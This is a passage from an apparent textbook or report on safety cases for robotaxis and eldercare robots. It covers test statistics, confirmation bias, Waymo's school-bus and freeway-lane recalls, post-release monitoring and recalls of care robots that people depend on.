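At 17 miles per hour (7.6 m/s), the car needs 1.2 seconds to stop, so it needs a gap of about 1.7 metres. If the gap is only one metre, it must slow to under 9 miles per hour. A rule that let the car pass before the person arrives would be less strict, but the software would then have to choose correctly between braking and driving on.

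The proof and the brake tests are strong evidence, but the track runs are weaker. If the car started braking in time in all 300 runs, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it brakes late in no more than 1% of cases. This bound applies only to people who look and move like the dummy.

The objection about children is serious, because no city would accept cars slow enough to stop for anyone who might run out from behind a parked van. The maker should not avoid the problem by calling a running child unforeseeable. It could limit the claim to people who walk, list people who run as a residual risk, and add a lower speed limit near schools and playgrounds. A regulator could then see the choice and could reject it.

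For the lifting robot, 3,000 transfers without a slip show with about 95% confidence that it drops someone in no more than one transfer in a thousand. A resident who needs six transfers a day has about 2,190 a year, so this evidence is consistent with the robot dropping her twice a year. Testing alone can't support a claim that it won't drop her. A strap that holds her if the arms let go would help more, because engineers know how to test a strap, but the safety case would then depend on a carer fastening it every time.

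The maker also needs a second claim that limits pressure on the body. Without it, the robot could satisfy the first claim by gripping harder, as AIREC's policies learned to do. The maker would learn more from tests with volunteers who wear nightclothes and wriggle on purpose, attached to a hoist in case the robot fails, than from another thousand mannequin tests.

### Questions for a regulator, a city or a care home

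A judge who can't inspect a neural network can still ask:

- **When did you set the limits of use?** Suppose a robot succeeds in 34 of 40 flats and fails in the six with dark carpets. The maker may reasonably exclude dark carpets, but it can't then report 34 successes out of 34, because it chose those flats after seeing the results. It needs new tests. Even 34 new successes would allow a failure rate of about 9%.
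- **What was your worst result within the limits?** A maker that gives only an average may be hiding poor results at night or with residents who have a tremor. It should report each important condition separately, with the number of tests.
- **Which software produced each result?** The Center for Auto Safety's *Autonomously Unsafe?* (2026), from an American advocacy group, mentions critics who say that Waymo's safety statistics rely on outdated configurations. Older evidence can still be useful, but the maker should explain what has changed and which tests it has repeated.
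- **What would prove you wrong?** A good answer names an event or a rate, such as two late braking responses in a month, and says what the company would then do. "We continuously monitor safety" is not an answer, because no result would contradict it.
- **Who tried to show that the machine is unsafe?** The judge should ask what they found, who paid them and whether they could see all the data.

A city should also ask what happens when every car needs help at once, and how quickly a fire crew can reach someone who can move a car. A care-home manager should ask which residents fall outside the limits and what the maker assumes staff will do at night. If the safety case relies on a second carer and only one works nights, it does not apply to that home at night, however well the robot performs.

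### Who can check a care robot's case

Often nobody outside the company checks the machine-learning part. The new European machinery rules will require outside assessment only for a few kinds of machine, such as those with self-evolving safety functions. Medical-device law requires it above the lowest risk class. A maker that describes its robot as a household helper may avoid both requirements.

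A maker can also pay a testing laboratory to certify its robot against ISO 13482. In 2014 a Japanese certification body certified Panasonic's Resyone, a bed with one half that turns into a wheelchair, so nobody has to lift the user. A laboratory can check such a machine for trapped fingers, tipping and electrical faults. It would have much more trouble assessing a learned lifting policy, because the standard includes no test for one.

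The manager of a single home lacks the bargaining power to demand the maker's test data and the expertise to judge it. A large care chain, an insurer or a public health service could make access to the data a condition of buying or insuring the robots, and hire a specialist to read the safety case. The home's own nurses and physiotherapists would still have to check the assumptions about residents, floors and staffing, which they know better than laboratory staff do. They could test the robot on mannequins first and then supervise every lift for several months, though this would miss rare problems.

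Robotaxis get more outside attention than eldercare robots, but it does not always extend to the safety case for the driving software. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, reports that Tesla certified its own robotaxi, while its rival Zoox asked the federal regulator for approval and got it. That dispute concerns vehicle standards.

### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

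Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She prefers to ask engineers how the system could cause harm.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades, and the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open. Several organisations had handled the safety case, but hardly anyone had treated it as a real investigation.

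One response is to make the search for faults part of the case. Bloomfield and colleagues ask authors to write down "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. A defeater may be evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of a robotaxi braking late for a pedestrian, or a weakness in the claim's support, such as test-track dummies that all wore bright jackets. The authors must then answer the defeater or weaken the claim. They can also write a counter-case, which argues that the whole claim is false.

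Another response is to have different people write and check the safety case. Waymo has a team write its case independently of those who developed and run its safety methods. The owners of those methods check that the team has described the methods correctly, and another independent reviewer looks for bias. This should catch some errors, but they all work within Waymo, whose business depends on releasing the software.

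A company has to decide whether to release its product with or without a safety case, and a safety case makes its reasons easier to examine. This helps the public only if someone with no stake in the release can read the case. Defeaters have a similar weakness, because the case's author can choose easy ones and answer them all.

There seems to be little experimental evidence on how well any of these methods work. A regulator could collect some by planting ten errors in a copy of a safety case before giving it to the assessors. If they find only six, they have probably missed some of the real errors too. The regulator could also pay outsiders to write the counter-case. For a lifting robot, the outsiders should include a nurse who has seen how people slip out of slings.

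## Keeping the claim true after release

A safety case applies to particular software in the places and conditions that its authors studied. After release, all of these change. Road crews close lanes overnight, and schools reopen after a summer when the cars met hardly any school buses. The company retrains its models and sends out new versions. It also opens in new cities, and a larger fleet meets rare conditions more often even if nothing else changes. Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week in October 2025 and now drive more than 4 million. During that time they repeatedly passed stopped school buses and entered closed freeway lanes, and both problems continued after a fix.

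### Noticing a problem and responding to it

A federal order requires robotaxi companies to report crashes. When one of its cars collided with a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. But the order doesn't require a report when a car drives past a school bus without touching anyone.

Companies and regulators therefore also need leading indicators, events that happen more often than injuries and may warn of them. Examples include traffic violations, hard braking, complaints and requests for remote help.

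Before releasing a new version, engineers run regression tests, which repeat tests that earlier versions passed, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. Companies also send the new version to a few cars first.

If a safety defect reaches vehicles on the road, an American manufacturer has to file a recall with NHTSA and describe the remedy. Because a robotaxi company owns its cars and can send them new software, a recall rarely requires a trip to a garage. The company can also change where the cars go. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars from driving when and where the risk of flooding was high. This was an interim remedy for 3,791 vehicles,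 and NHTSA required an amended report describing the final one. Regulators can also impose such limits by restricting a company's permit.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, in both directions if the road is undivided. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus. It stopped at first, then drove round the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report. It opened an investigation on 17 October and thought it highly likely that there had been similar incidents (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

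NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software calculated that it was in the bus's way. A regression test that ended once the car had stopped would have missed this error.

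A small trial of the release would probably have missed the fault too. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, or about one every four days across 3,067 vehicles. A four-week trial on 100 cars would have covered about as much driving as the whole fleet does in a day, so the expected number of citations would have been about 0.2.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and a safety committee approved an urgent fix on the 30th. All the affected cars had it by 17 November. On 2 December, the company's Safety Board decided on a recall after reviewing information that included how often human drivers pass school buses. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Although the cars already had the fix, the filing was useful because it put the defect, cause and remedy on record, and NHTSA could later check the cars' behaviour against it.

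Cameras on school buses in Austin recorded Waymo cars passing the buses illegally. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, and that Atlanta's schools recorded six. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

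The violations continued. Education Week (2026) reports that by late January, Austin had counted 23, and both districts had asked Waymo not to offer rides during school pick-up and drop-off hours.

One of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on 12 January a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car drove by, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. The car had responded correctly until it received the wrong answer, so testing the driving software alone would not have revealed the problem.

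On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. The agency says most of the incidents it identified came after 17 November 2025. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding and that the total incident count is not public. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, which is encouraging, although a citation depends on a camera or a police officer seeing the car.

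The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, during which the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles. If the cars averaged 3 million miles a week over the following year's 35 or so school weeks, they drove 105 million, nearly six times as far. Equal numbers of incidents before and after would then mean that the rate per mile had fallen by more than 80%. A better measure would be the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally. NHTSA asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), but it does not seem to have published the answer. Whatever the rate, the fix did not ensure that the cars stopped for buses as the law requires.

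### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway problems began with planned road closures. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures.

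On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, The Washington Times (2026) reports. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It concluded that the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

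Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated them between 16 and 29 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them a higher priority and slow the car if it might already be inside one. The company resumed driving on freeways on 25 June.

By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the new recall documents, which list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

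The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from testing or operating on the state's freeways from 11 November. It called the repeated entries an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, and said the restriction would stay until Waymo showed it had corrected the problem. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It had used freeways in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

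On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers's account of the documents. (At least one press report gave 3,871, the figure in the June filing.) The first concerns closed freeway lanes, which Waymo says a car may enter and continue along in "unusual circumstances". Waymo says that nobody has reported a collision or injury from these events and that it is still working on a remedy. For now, it is keeping its cars off freeways.

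The second recall concerns junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. If a lorry hides an officer who has just told a car to stop, the car should keep waiting, but somebody has to decide for how long.

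A careful maker would have foreseen all of these conditions. Every American driver's handbook covers school buses and roadworks, and Waymo had written software for both. Listing a condition is necessary, but it does not show that the car will behave properly in it.

The filings also show that better perception would not have been enough. The car on the flooded road had detected the water. The cars that drove past school buses did so to avoid blocking them, and some of those in the construction zones were acting to avoid other hazards. Each aim was sensible, but the cars gave priority to the wrong one. The home robot's rules about fires and refused help conflicted in a similar way. Testing each aim separately can miss this kind of fault, so the tests need to include situations in which two aims conflict.

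### Acting on violations that hurt nobody

In announcing the school-bus recall, Waymo said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That record is compatible with repeated violations. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, the chance that the 25 passes recorded in Austin and Atlanta would injure nobody would be 0.999²⁵, or about 98%. A regulator who relied on injuries to reveal the fault would wait a very long time and learn of it only after a child was hurt.

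The same arithmetic can support letting the company keep operating. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and five of them passed the one in Austin on 12 January. If a regulator stopped the robotaxis, some passengers would travel with human drivers, who crash more often. If a pause during school hours moved 100,000 miles a week to average drivers, who have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles compared with Waymo's 0.01, it would add about 0.7 serious crashes over a 36-week school year. The illegal passes might well cause less harm than that. The calculation overstates the risk from human drivers at those hours, since few of them are drunk in the morning, but it shows that a pause can also cause harm.

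That argument is weaker for freeways because Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes them. The people at risk there also include road workers, who stand close to traffic because they expect the cones to keep it away. Children who cross in front of a school bus rely on the stop arm in the same way. An injury rate doesn't measure whether people can still rely on protections like these.

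Regulators should therefore act on repeated violations, but they don't have to stop the whole service. California's order is a reasonable model. The department acted after earlier corrective measures had failed, and it barred the cars from freeways but still allowed them on city streets. For school buses, a regulator could require the car to stay stopped while it detects an extended stop arm, even if a remote assistant tells it to go. This would delay passengers by a few minutes and might leave a car stuck behind a broken-down bus, so someone would need a slower, more careful way to release it.

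Waymo has in effect accepted the principle by filing the school-bus and closed-lane recalls even though no collision had occurred. The disagreement is about how many violations a regulator should tolerate after a company says it has fixed the problem.

### Who would notice a care robot getting worse?

The school-bus violations were discovered because buses have cameras, schools keep count and journalists were interested. A robot in a flat has no such observers, so if it begins to miss one reminder in ten, the only witness may be the person who needed reminding.

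The US Food and Drug Administration requires makers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Nursing homes have reporting duties too, but families do not. Makers that sell the robot as a household product must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard. European law has similar duties for devices and consumer products. All of these duties depend on somebody recognising that the robot contributed to the harm. When a fall detector misses a fall, a relative may attribute the harm to the fall alone and not realise that the detector failed.

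Public registers are not a reliable record of minor injuries from eldercare robots. The Machine Record collects incidents involving commercial robots of all kinds, but it relies heavily on published reports, and newspapers rarely report a bruise after a robot transfers someone. Its entry *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, for example, is based on three press articles.

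The maker could count small failures instead. Suppose a robot hands over 100 cups a week and normally spills two. If the maker investigates whenever there are six or more spills in a week, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once every 60 weeks. If the true rate rises to six a week, the alarm will come after about two weeks on average, far sooner than if the maker waited for a scald. The robot would have to detect its own spills, though, and a failing camera could miss the extra ones. A carer could check the robot's count by tallying spills one day a month.

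A software update could also make a robot worse overnight without anyone in the home knowing that it had changed. The new European machinery regulation will require machines to log each version of safety software uploaded to them and keep the record for five years after the upload. The log will help investigators after an accident, but it won't protect a woman whose updated robot now approaches from her blind side. The maker should tell the household in plain words what will change, install the update when a carer is present and keep the old version ready. If the family agrees, the maker could also test the new software on recordings from that home first. If the robot lifts people, someone needs to stand by for the first few transfers after an update.

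### When the user's health changes

A rise from two spills to six may mean that the robot's gripper has worn or that the person's tremor has worsened, and the count can't show which. In either case, the evidence from the first day no longer applies, and someone has to assess the robot and the person together.

A fall, a hospital stay, a stroke, marked weight loss or a new sedative should each prompt a reassessment before the robot resumes physical help. American nursing homes already have to reassess a resident within 14 days of determining that their condition has changed significantly. They could include the robot's use in that assessment, but two weeks is too long for it to keep lifting someone who has just broken a hip. The lifting should stop at once and resume only when a nurse or physiotherapist agrees.

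In a private home there may be no nurse to make that decision. A relative could tell the maker about a new diagnosis, but may not realise that it affects the robot's use, or may keep quiet for fear of losing the robot. If the user agrees, the maker could ask a few questions each month and watch for slower answers or more refusals. The carer's health matters as well. Robbie's routine depends on Brenda Marquis coming home from the shops. If she went into hospital for a week, the arrangement that made the robot acceptable would no longer exist, even if Brian's dementia were no worse.

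### Recalling a machine that someone depends on

When Waymo stopped using freeways, its passengers took a longer ride or another car. A woman whose robot gets her out of bed may have no other way to get up. If the maker disables the robot to protect her from a rare fault, she may miss meals, medicine or the toilet that same morning.

Medical devices offer a precedent. In 2021 Philips recalled millions of sleep-apnoea machines and ventilators because foam inside them could break down and patients might inhale it. The company told patients who needed a ventilator to stay alive not to stop using it before talking to their doctor. Repairs and replacements took years, and many patients had to choose between a machine with a known defect and no treatment.

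A maker of care robots could reduce this problem by designing them so that each function can be switched off separately, much as Waymo stopped driving on freeways but continued on city streets. A robot that can no longer lift could still call for help and remind its owner to drink. People would have to take over the lifting, and a large recall would require many of them. Suppose that 1,000 robots in private homes each do six transfers a day. If every transfer needs two carers for 20 minutes, including travel, replacing the robots would take 4,000 hours of work a day, or 500 eight-hour shifts. No care agency has that many spare carers. The maker would have to arrange some cover in advance, recall the robots in stages where the danger allowed it, and make sure that each home kept a manual hoist and had someone trained to use it.

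Support can also end without a recall. In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing and that Moxie, its companion robot for children, would stop working because it depended on the company's servers. Embodied later gave owners a way to run the robot without those servers. A similar fix would keep a lifting robot working but leave nobody responsible for finding and repairing new faults.
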